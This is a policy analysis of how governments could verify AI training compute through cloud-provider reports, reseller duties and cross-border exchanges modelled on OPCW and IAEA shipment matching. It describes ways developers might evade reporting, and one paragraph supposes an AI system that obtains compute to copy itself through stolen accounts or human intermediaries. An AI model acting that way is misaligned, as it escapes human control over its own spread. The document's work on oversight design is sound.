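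Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal, Kaikyo would have needed its own customer identification program, with the same checks on customers and their owners as an American provider's. The American provider would have had to certify Kaikyo's program to the Commerce Department every year and give officials a copy within ten days of a request.

Kaikyo would also have had to report Aubrac's training run to the American provider, which would have passed the report on to the Department. Kaikyo's 15 days to report could start when it learned of the run, but the provider's 30 days started with the transaction. If Kaikyo discovered 40 days after the transaction that Aubrac was training a large model, the provider's deadline would already have passed.

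The provider would have had to enforce these duties. If it had evidence that Kaikyo was not reporting training runs, it would have had to notify Kaikyo, ask for written proof that Kaikyo had fixed the problem, and suspend Kaikyo's service if the failure continued. If the provider knew that Kaikyo had neglected its identification program and had not corrected this, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

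This was a strong sanction, but it depended on evidence reaching the provider. The provider had no express duty to audit its resellers and would lose a customer by cutting one off. The reports would also have shown the provider its reseller's largest customers, and it might want to sell to them directly. Resellers could instead report to the authority and give the provider only a receipt. This would protect their customer lists and still let the provider refuse service to a reseller without a receipt.

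The proposal treated American resellers as providers, so they would have reported directly to the Department. They could have agreed to adopt the original provider's identification program instead of writing their own.

The rule was less clear about longer chains of resellers. Its preamble described a foreign reseller as a company with an account at an American provider, but its text required only an account for reselling computing services. A company that bought compute from Kaikyo and resold it might therefore have fallen outside the reseller duties. Kaikyo would have known that company's name, but perhaps not Aubrac's. According to National Law Review, the November 2026 remote-access rule covers access through an intermediary, but only when the compute is for companies from China and the other restricted countries.

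Nobody seems to know how large the resale market is. In 2024 the Department could not estimate the number of foreign resellers because American providers treat that information as confidential. The annual certifications would have produced the first list of them.

Some of the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, also resell capacity. When Google rents chips from SpaceX, for example, SpaceX may not know whether Google will use them itself or rent them to customers. At the small end of the market, online marketplaces let owners of spare chips rent them out, often by the hour. The machines may be spread across many buildings, which makes them poorly suited to a single very large run.

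Resale between large companies can also make an authority count the same compute twice. If CoreWeave reports 50 million chip-hours sold to Microsoft, and Microsoft reports the same 50 million sold to OpenAI, adding the two reports gives 100 million. Each provider should therefore have to report how many of the chip-hours it sold were rented from another company.

### Splitting a run among providers

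Developers often have ordinary reasons to use several providers. A chip shortage can force a developer to take capacity from whichever providers have it. A developer can also pre-train a model in one provider's data centre, copy the parameters to another's and continue with reinforcement learning there. Each provider would then report its own part of the work accurately.

Suppose Aubrac rents 10 million chip-hours from each of eight providers. At peak speed with 8-bit numbers, each provider's chips could perform at most 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so each record on its own would rule out Aubrac having trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. But all eight providers' chips together, running at 35% of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, would perform about 1.0 × 10^26 operations.

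If providers had to report only customers above 14 million chip-hours, the authority would receive nothing about Aubrac. With a threshold of 2 million chip-hours, about $4 million of compute at $2 an hour, it would receive all eight reports and could add them up if they carried the same company identifier. A developer would need about 40 providers to keep a run of 10^26 operations below the lower threshold, more than the 25 or so American providers in the Department's low estimate. The authority would have more reports to read, but it would need only the customer's identity and chip-hours until a total looked large.

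Some bank customers avoid cash reports by splitting their deposits across accounts and days, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim expected developers to try something similar with compute. US law makes structuring itself a crime, and a reporting rule for compute could likewise prohibit splitting a rental to avoid a report.

**Training across distant sites.** Using several providers one after another is technically easy, but dividing a single stage of training among them is much harder. Ordinary large-scale training relies on very fast links between chips, and the internet is far too slow to provide them. According to *Agora* (2026), it also relies on chips of the same type and a stable pool of machines under one operator, because one slow or failed chip can hold up all the others.

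Newer methods get around this by communicating less often. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data for many batches. The sites then exchange their changes to the parameters, usually in compressed form, combine them and carry on from the same point. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, did this once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). If a site sent each change as a 16-bit number, it would send 20 gigabytes each time, an average of about 70 megabits a second. Each server in the cluster that Microsoft built for OpenAI in Iowa had a connection more than 5,000 times faster.

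*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reviews several earlier runs of this kind, and *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports what it describes as the largest so far.

| Run | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' computers, 2021 | 72.5 million | Finished in 22 days, against more than three months on one eight-chip server |
| Nvidia T4 chips on slow links | 1 billion | About 20% throughput overhead compared with centralised training |
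| Public run, 2025 | 7.5 billion | Participants divided the model itself among them |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | Still training when *Covenant-72B* appeared |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Competitive with centrally trained models, such as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B |

These runs are still small. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, puts INTELLECT-1's training at 6 × 10^22 operations. If Covenant-72B used the same amount of text, it took about 4.3 × 10^23, less than 0.5% of the American threshold of 10^26. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so the comparison shows only that models trained across distant sites can match an older model of similar size.

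The compute used would have grown about sevenfold between the two runs. At that pace, distributed training would reach 10^26 operations in roughly four to six years, although two runs are a poor basis for a forecast. *Covenant-72B* suggests the methods can scale to the largest training tasks, but nobody has shown this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says governments could lose the ability to physically detect the largest runs within a decade.

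These experiments may understate what a rich developer could do, because many of the participants had modest hardware. A developer that rented 5,000 chips at each of eight sites would have fast links within each site and would need the slow methods only between sites. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $159 million at $2 per chip-hour, so a 20% overhead from lost efficiency would still add roughly $32–40 million. That is a lot to pay to avoid today's reporting duties, but it might seem worthwhile if a government limited the size of training runs.

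Providers could try to detect a divided training run by looking for groups of chips that regularly exchange large amounts of data with the same outside addresses. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that this would be difficult unless providers shared information, and that developers could probably disguise the pattern. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses stronger measures for governments that want to restrain dangerous AI development. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, since each site needs enough memory for its part of the work, or lower the size at which monitoring begins. They could also ask internet service providers or intelligence agencies to look for suspicious transfers. These measures would be far more intrusive than a provider's report on its large customers.

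The internet scholar Milton Mueller makes a broader objection, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes as the strongest sceptical position. He argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. This is persuasive for small models, which people can train almost anywhere, but less so for the largest training runs, which for now need tens of thousands of specialised chips.

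**Pooling providers' records.** Providers could find training runs split between them earlier if they compared records, but US antitrust law may restrict this. Competitors could use each other's customer names and sales to divide the market or coordinate prices. Customers also expect confidentiality. The 2024 proposed rule would have required providers to keep their identity records from third parties. It made an exception for sharing security practices and threat information, but this would not obviously cover an honest customer's chip-hours.

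Egan and Heim recommended that the Commerce Department work with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to publish guidance on what providers may share. As a precedent, they cited a statement by the Justice Department and the FTC that well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress could also protect sharing among providers by statute. To limit what each company learns, Egan and Heim suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists.

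A simpler arrangement would have providers send their records only to the authority. That would avoid most of the antitrust problem, though the Stored Communications Act would still be an obstacle in the United States. Sharing records among providers would mainly help stop a customer during a run, before the authority had compared the reports. Both approaches fail if the customer uses a different identity with each provider.

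### False identities and shell companies

Checks against business registers should catch many customers who give a provider an invented name. A shell company is harder to deal with because it really exists, with a registration and often a bank account, though it does little or no business of its own. Another company may own it, and a third may own that one, so the beneficial owner can be several steps away from the customer. A provider that checks only the customer's registration will find nothing wrong.

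US prosecutors have brought cases against people accused of using multiple identities or a front company to obtain computing power or chips. In 2024 a Nebraska man pleaded guilty to wire fraud after using various names and companies to get more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud providers. He used it to mine cryptocurrency and did not pay for it. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with illegally exporting Nvidia chips to China, alleging that they bought chips through a Florida company that had a real-estate name but had never handled any property.

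Banks' document checks make it harder to open an account in an invented name, but they have not stopped people from hiding behind real companies. According to Egan and Heim, American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, yet shell companies still made enforcement difficult for the Treasury. The Treasury responded with a rule requiring companies registered in the United States to report who controls them, starting in January 2024. In March 2025 it exempted companies formed in the United States, so a cloud provider cannot rely on that register to find the owner of an American shell company.

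Besides ownership checks, Egan and Heim proposed that a provider could treat an unclear source of funding as a warning sign and make the customer explain it or lose access. Providers would also look for one customer posing as several, which they probably do already to enforce their terms of service. Because few customers rent enough compute to train a leading model, Egan and Heim thought a government team could investigate some of them itself. For a rental of 37,000 chips, an official could reasonably ask to meet the customer's engineers and see where the money came from.

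Egan and Heim also noted that the customer might be an AI system. A system that behaved like a computer worm might try to obtain more compute, for example to copy itself, so they said identity checks should ensure that only legitimate legal entities can rent compute. Their scheme would do little to stop such a system, because running a copy of a model takes far less compute than their threshold. The 2024 proposal's checks on all foreign accounts would have covered smaller rentals, but would not have stopped an AI system that used a stolen account or rented through a person who passed the checks.

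### Why large runs are harder to hide

For a run of 10^26 operations today, resale probably weakens the check more than split accounts or false identities do. It is legal and common, it need not slow the training, and the provider's report can be accurate without naming the developer. Requiring resellers to report their customers would solve much of the problem, as long as the requirement covered every reseller in the chain.

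Splitting a training run among several providers is the next concern. It can keep the run out of the reports altogether if the reporting threshold is high, but dividing the main stage of training is expensive and nobody has shown that it works at this scale. If distributed training improves quickly, splitting could become the bigger problem, because no single company would have a record of the whole run.

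False identities weaken the check least, because the provider would still report a very large customer, and officials who found no matching declaration would have a reason to investigate. A shell company could delay them, but its owners would have to stay hidden while it paid about $159 million.

These methods are harder to use for a large order. Egan and Heim point out that chips are scarce, so a customer who wants thousands has to request them in advance from a sales team that wants to be sure of payment. The sum involved in the Nebraska fraud was about 2% of the cost of a run of 10^26 operations, and a company with no products or known investors would attract much more attention if it asked for 37,000 chips.

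The size of a run is less of a safeguard at the European threshold of 10^25 operations. Such a run takes about 3,700 chips for 90 days and costs around $16 million, so more resellers could supply it and more companies could plausibly pay for it. Covenant-72B used about a twenty-third of that compute, on the same assumption about its training text.

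## Exchanging cloud reports between countries

When a developer trains a model abroad, one government may hold the developer's declaration and another the cloud provider's report. Neither can compare the figures unless they exchange them.

For decades, governments have tried to compare the sending and receiving countries' records of cross-border shipments, first for nuclear material and later for chemicals that could be used in weapons. The records often don't match, usually for reasons other than cheating.

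### Who could check whom

Suppose a group of states agrees that each member will collect declarations from developers based in that state and cloud reports from data centres on its territory. What the members can check then depends on where the developer and the provider are.

| | Both companies' states are in the agreement | At least one state is outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and provider in the same state | That state has both records and can compare them. Other members have neither unless it passes them on | Members receive neither record |
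| Developer and provider in different states | One state has the declaration and the other has the cloud report, so each can check the other's company | Members have half of the record, or none of it |

If the fictional Aubrac AI trains on a French cloud, France can compare the cloud provider's report with Aubrac's declaration by itself. This gives other members little assurance, because a government that wants its leading laboratory to succeed might accept a poor explanation for a mismatch. If Aubrac instead rents from Kaikyo Cloud in Japan, the two companies could still collude, but neither government could decide the result alone.

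When only one of the two states involved is a member, the state with the data centres is in a stronger position than the developer's home state. If Aubrac rents in a non-member country, France has the declaration and can demand Aubrac's invoices, but it cannot make the provider confirm them. If a developer from a non-member country rents from Kaikyo, Japan knows the customer's name and chip-hours but has no declaration to check them against. However, Japan could forbid Kaikyo to serve very large customers that refuse to declare. An agreement that could attract only a few states would therefore gain most from those with many data centres.

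Developers don't always declare to their home government. If an American company trains on an American cloud and offers the model in the European Union, the European Commission would need the cloud provider's record from the United States, even though both companies are American.

The members would also have to decide which state reports for a provider that operates abroad. The simplest rule is that the state where the chips are located reports, because its officials can visit the data center.

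### Matching chemical shipments

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts the chemicals it controls into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and substances with few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 contains weapons ingredients with some industrial use, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics.

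Each member state of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) must declare to the organisation every year how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it imported from and exported to each partner country. The OPCW reminded members of their annual duties in April 2026 in *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). OPCW staff compare each state's declared exports with its partners' declared imports.

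According to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), a discrepancy exists when the exporting and importing states' figures differ by more than the chemical's declaration threshold, or when one state declares an export above the threshold and the other declares no import. The thresholds range from 1 kilogram for the most sensitive Schedule 2 chemicals to 30 tonnes for Schedule 3.

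Most of the larger transfers fail this test. For 2023, states declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals to one another, according to OPCW (2025). Of the 807 above the threshold, 567 (70%) showed discrepancies, involving 89 states. For 2019, 581 of 817 (71%) did. Member states had by then adopted decisions meant to harmonise their reporting, according to the WTO, but the rate has hardly changed.

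The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) explains the usual causes, and most have a close equivalent in cloud computing.

| Cause of a chemical discrepancy | Likely equivalent in cloud reports |
|---|---|
| One state reports kilograms and the other tonnes | One company counts chip-hours and the other counts server-hours, which differ by a factor of eight on eight-chip servers |
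| A state names the wrong chemical | A company names the wrong chip. Nvidia's B200 has more than twice the processing performance of its H100 |
| A state counts the weight of a whole mixture instead of the listed chemical in it | A company counts ordinary processors as well as AI chips |
| A shipment leaves in December and arrives in January | A training run continues over New Year |
| A state applies the threshold to each company instead of to the national total | A state ignores several smaller contracts with the same customer |
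| An exporter names a country that the goods only passed through | A provider names the reseller's country instead of the developer's |

To resolve a discrepancy, the OPCW writes to the states concerned, and each state checks its records and chooses a cause from a list. In the OPCW's worked example, one state declares exports of 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and the other declares imports of 20 tonnes. The exporter then finds that 20 of its 55 tonnes were a different chemical, so it corrects its figure to 35 tonnes. The remaining gap of 15 tonnes is below the threshold, and the OPCW closes the case.

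A state that chooses "drafting error" lets the OPCW amend its declaration. If a shipment left in one year and arrived in the next, the OPCW subtracts the quantity from both years' discrepancies without amending any declaration. A state can also reply that its figures are right and that it cannot explain the difference. The discrepancy then remains unless the other state finds a mistake.

A mismatch is weak evidence of dishonesty if most honest transfers also fail to match. Suppose almost all the discrepancies are innocent, so that about 70% of honest transfers fail to match. Even if every dishonest transfer also failed to match, a mismatch would raise the odds of dishonesty by a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. An official who initially thought a transfer had a 1% chance of being dishonest would raise that estimate to about 1.4%.

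The result is very different for Schedule 1 chemicals. For 2023, states declared 29 transfers, and both the sender and the receiver notified and declared 28 of them. The states involved have only a handful of transfers to track, and they notify each one separately instead of adding up a year's trade by many companies. Very large compute rentals, perhaps a few dozen a year, are more like Schedule 1 transfers than like the trade in industrial chemicals.

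Even with better forms, matching would also miss activity that stays within one country. Syria's domestic production of chemical weapons never appeared in another country's trade figures. After OPCW specialists questioned gaps in its initial declaration, Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites and six chemical warfare agents, among other things. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues that the OPCW had raised were still open. Similarly, if a state hid a training run on a domestic cloud, the run would not appear in other members' cloud reports.

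The Convention handles non-members partly by restricting trade. Its members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, according to the United Nations. They can still sell Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members, and seven members declared such exports to three non-members for 2023. An AI agreement could similarly let members' cloud providers rent modest clusters to anyone but reserve the largest for customers that are from member states or that file a declaration in the provider's country.

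### Matching nuclear shipments

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses into weapons, partly by comparing reports of shipments with reports of receipts, a process called transit matching. States with comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all their nuclear material, must report transfers within set periods. The nuclear-weapon states report theirs voluntarily, as *Transit Matching for International Safeguards* (2014) explains.

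A facility reports each change in its stock of nuclear material to its national authority, which passes the reports to the IAEA, typically every month. Under US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, a report identifies the batch, date, shipper and recipient. The IAEA's software then looks for a receipt matching each shipment, and staff try to match the rest by hand.

Gilligan, Snow and colleagues (2016), in *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching*, found that the IAEA received about 900,000 transaction reports a year, about 500,000 of them on transfers. The agency's software matched about 95% of transfers within a country but only 25% of those between countries. Staff can match many of the remaining transfers themselves, so the unmatched 75% is not a failure rate like the OPCW's 70%. The low match rate between countries still shows how much work differences between national reporting systems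 create, even when both sides report individual batches.

The IAEA sends states lists of unmatched transfers in a quarterly notice on imports and a half-yearly statement. Some states promptly ask the facility what happened and send a correction. Others leave cases open for months, years or even decades, which makes them harder to resolve. Gilligan and colleagues blamed inaccurate reports more than late ones.

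Some mismatches reflect physical events. In one training case, a ship breaks down and returns to port after the exporting state has reported the shipment. In another, the exporter has used the code of a facility that no longer operates. A receiver may also split one batch into several or combine several into one. In *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype*, Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues (2019) therefore suggested giving each attempted match a graded score, which could help inspectors choose where to look. Cloud reports would need something similar, because one training run can take several contracts and one contract can cover several runs.

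Voluntary reporting causes further gaps. Some of the countries with the most nuclear material are among those with the weakest duty to report it. A nuclear-weapon state may choose to report a shipment when the receiving state does not report its arrival, or may leave out details that the software needs.

Gilligan and colleagues also recommend that the receiver first report the shipper's batch name and weight and correct the weight afterwards, which makes it much easier for a computer to pair the two reports. But if the receiver copies the weight and never corrects it, the match shows only that both sides have the same paperwork. For imports, American companies must even fill in both the supplier's and the receiver's parts of the form. IAEA inspectors may also measure material and investigate differences between shippers and receivers, so the agency does not rely on matching alone.

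Providers and developers should copy each other's contract numbers, which serve only to match the two reports. Each should take the chip-hours from its own records.

### Agreeing on units, thresholds and deadlines

An exchange of cloud reports could avoid many of these problems if the members agreed on the form before anyone filed it. Each report would state chip-hours separately for every chip model, as states declare each chemical separately. It would use one company identifier and list the hours month by month.

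The monthly figures would let an official see immediately when two countries' annual totals differ only because a rental runs past the New Year. Suppose Aubrac rents Kaikyo's 100,000 chips for 90 days from 1 December. Kaikyo bills 74 million chip-hours in December and 142 million the following year. If Aubrac declares all 216 million in the year it finishes, the French and Japanese totals will differ by 74 million in both years, though both companies are honest.

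A developer that splits its rental among several Japanese providers could stay below the reporting threshold at each one, and so be missing from Japan's reports while still appearing in France's declarations. The members should therefore apply the threshold to everything a corporate group rents in a country, which means collecting reports on smaller rentals too.

Countries should also decide in advance how large a difference to question. The IAEA chooses an acceptable false alarm rate, often about 1%, before it runs a statistical test, to limit how many innocent differences it has to investigate. A tolerance of about 5% should be enough for chip-hours.

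The OPCW's annual cycle would be too slow. The OPCW compared 2023 transfers in 2024 and published the result in 2025, by which time a developer might have replaced its model twice. Monthly reports, with perhaps 30 days to answer a question, would suit training runs better. Gilligan and colleagues suggest that the IAEA could publish the number of unmatched transfers by country, which would embarrass slow governments. An AI agreement could publish similar counts without naming companies.

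### Cloud records in proposals to verify AI agreements

Researchers who design ways to verify international AI agreements have given cloud reports a small role. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists methods that a state could use without another state's cooperation, including satellite and thermal images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. It also lists methods that require access to the country, such as inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Neither list includes providers' routine reports, but financial intelligence could detect a large payment to a cloud company, and an inspector auditing a developer's documents might ask for its cloud invoices.

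A more technical 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues describes six layers of verification, none of which is a cloud provider's report. One layer uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programs. Baker and colleagues treat the layers as largely independent, so a state would have to defeat several at once. Much of the technology still needs development and testing.

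*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is a 2025 overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. It concludes that many of the ideal technical ways to verify such agreements are not yet feasible, but that physical access, such as data-centre inspections, can often substitute for them.

These proposals mainly address governments that might break an agreement. They put chips and inspections ahead of cloud reports because a government that wanted to hide a training run could order a provider to leave it out of a report, but would find it harder to fake a building full of working machines in front of a foreign inspector. Cloud reports suit the less demanding task of catching companies that understate their compute, when governments broadly trust each other's enforcement.

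The reports could still make inspections easier. An inspector who knew that Kaikyo had reported 100,000 chips and 216 million chip-hours for Aubrac could count the machines, read the electricity meter and look for a second large customer. Without the report, the inspector would have to work out from scratch what the site was doing.

An exchange would also make one kind of cheating riskier. To hide a run, a provider might book its hours to invented customers or to real ones that had not bought them. If some of those customers were foreign, their governments could ask them and learn that they had never rented the hours. A provider could avoid this by booking the hours to customers at home, if its own government didn't look closely.

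Nuclear facilities can use a similar trick on the IAEA by lending each other material so that inspectors count it twice. To prevent this, the IAEA inspects both facilities at about the same time. A cloud provider cannot easily move 100,000 installed chips between sites, but inspectors could still check serial numbers at two data centres on the same day.

### What governments and companies would want to withhold

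A competitor that saw Aubrac's monthly chip-hour totals could tell when it had begun a large run and guess when its next model would appear. Aubrac might reasonably worry that a foreign government would pass the totals to a laboratory it favoured. The members could wait to exchange reports until the developer released the model or a year had passed. That delay would do little harm if the aim was to check declarations, but it would be unacceptable under an agreement that limited the size of runs, because the developer would have finished an illegal run before the other members saw the report.

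Governments would also worry that a list of large customers and data-centre addresses could reveal military projects and give a foreign intelligence service a list of targets. States would probably insist on an exemption for military and intelligence work, much as the nuclear-weapon states kept their reporting voluntary. But an unlimited exemption would let a state avoid reporting any run by calling it military. The members could require each state to declare its total exempted chip-hours, without naming customers or sites, so that others would at least notice if the exemption covered half of a country's computing.

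Data-protection law is a smaller obstacle if countries exchange short records that leave out personal details. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects information about identifiable people, which would include the owners' names, contact details and logs of administrators' IP addresses in the 2024 proposed rule. It usually would not cover a company's registration number, chip model, monthly chip-hours or data centre. Governments could keep the personal details and release them only for a specific investigation. The Stored Communications Act is a harder problem for the United States, because its government would first need the power to collect the records.

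Some state-owned telecoms companies, such as China Telecom, rent out computing power. The same government may then control both the company that reports and the authority that checks the report. Other members should give reports from state-owned providers less weight and rely more on electricity data, chip deliveries and inspections. State ownership does not prove that a report is false, however, and governments can put pressure on private providers too.

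Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that most cloud providers were in the United States, so American officials would share more provider records in an exchange than they received. In return, they could get declarations that foreign developers file at home, and reports on American developers that train abroad. The United States might also have to offer other countries a reason to join. Egan and Heim mention a suggestion by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, that the United States should sell its most advanced chips only to buyers that agree to minimum standards.

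### Sharing less than the whole record

Governments could check each other's figures without handing over complete customer files. The least intrusive method is to exchange national totals, as countries do under the chemical treaty. Japan would tell France how many chip-hours French companies had rented in Japan, and France would compare this with what its developers said they had rented there. A gap would show that something was wrong but not which company was responsible. Totals can also reveal a single company's usage when the market is small. If Aubrac were the only French company renting a large cluster in Japan, the national total would show roughly how many chip-hours it had rented.

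A match-or-no-match service would give more precise results. France would send Aubrac's registration number and its declared 216 million chip-hours, and Japan would say only whether its records agreed to within 5%. Japan would learn Aubrac's figure, so the method protects the provider's record better than the developer's.

France could also abuse the exchange by asking repeatedly about different figures. About 70 questions would cover every possible total between 1 million and 1 billion chip-hours. If the answers also said whether the guess was too high or too low, seven questions would be enough. The members should therefore allow one question per filed declaration and let both sides keep a log.

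This service could not find a developer that had declared nothing, because France would have no figure to send. Japan would instead have to ask whether a particular large French customer had filed a declaration. If it had not, both governments would have a company to investigate. Private set intersection, the cryptographic method for comparing lists that Egan and Heim suggested for providers, could let the two governments find the companies that appear on both Japan's list of large French customers and France's list of declared developers. Japan would then know which of its customers were missing from the French list, without showing France the rest of its own list.

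A neutral body could receive both records, compare them and tell governments only about mismatches. Frazar and colleagues tested a similar division of access in prototype software for nuclear reports. A shared digital ledger showed all participants the information that states were willing to reveal, but only the IAEA and selected states could see sensitive details. The test used simulated data, so it did not show whether governments would accept the arrangement.

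The body for compute could be small, because it would have a few dozen large runs a year to match, compared with the IAEA's half a million transfers. But it would hold customer records from every member's cloud providers in one place, which would make it a very attractive target for spies. It could reduce this risk by receiving company identifiers in coded form and deleting records once they matched.

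Governments that reject all of this could still require providers to deposit sealed records. The IAEA does something similar at nuclear fuel plants, where operators continually submit data to a "mailbox" and inspectors arrive at random on short notice. Each month, a provider could send the neutral body a digital fingerprint of its customer records, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the customers. If a dispute arose two years later, the provider would open the file and the body could check whether it had been changed. The provider could still falsify the original records, but it would have to do so before knowing which customer would attract attention.

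### Official talks in late 2026

Countries have few cloud reports to exchange yet, because neither the United States nor the European Commission collects them on training runs. By late 2026, the United States and China had agreed to an official dialogue on AI, but neither had announced that the talks would cover cloud customers or the compute behind particular models. The chemical and nuclear treaties do not give the OPCW or the IAEA any authority over computing.

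A narrower arrangement between two authorities would be easier to start. If Malaysia added rental records to the disclosures it plans to require of data centres, the Commission could, with the developer's consent, ask Malaysia to confirm the chip-hours behind a single declaration. This would not require a treaty.
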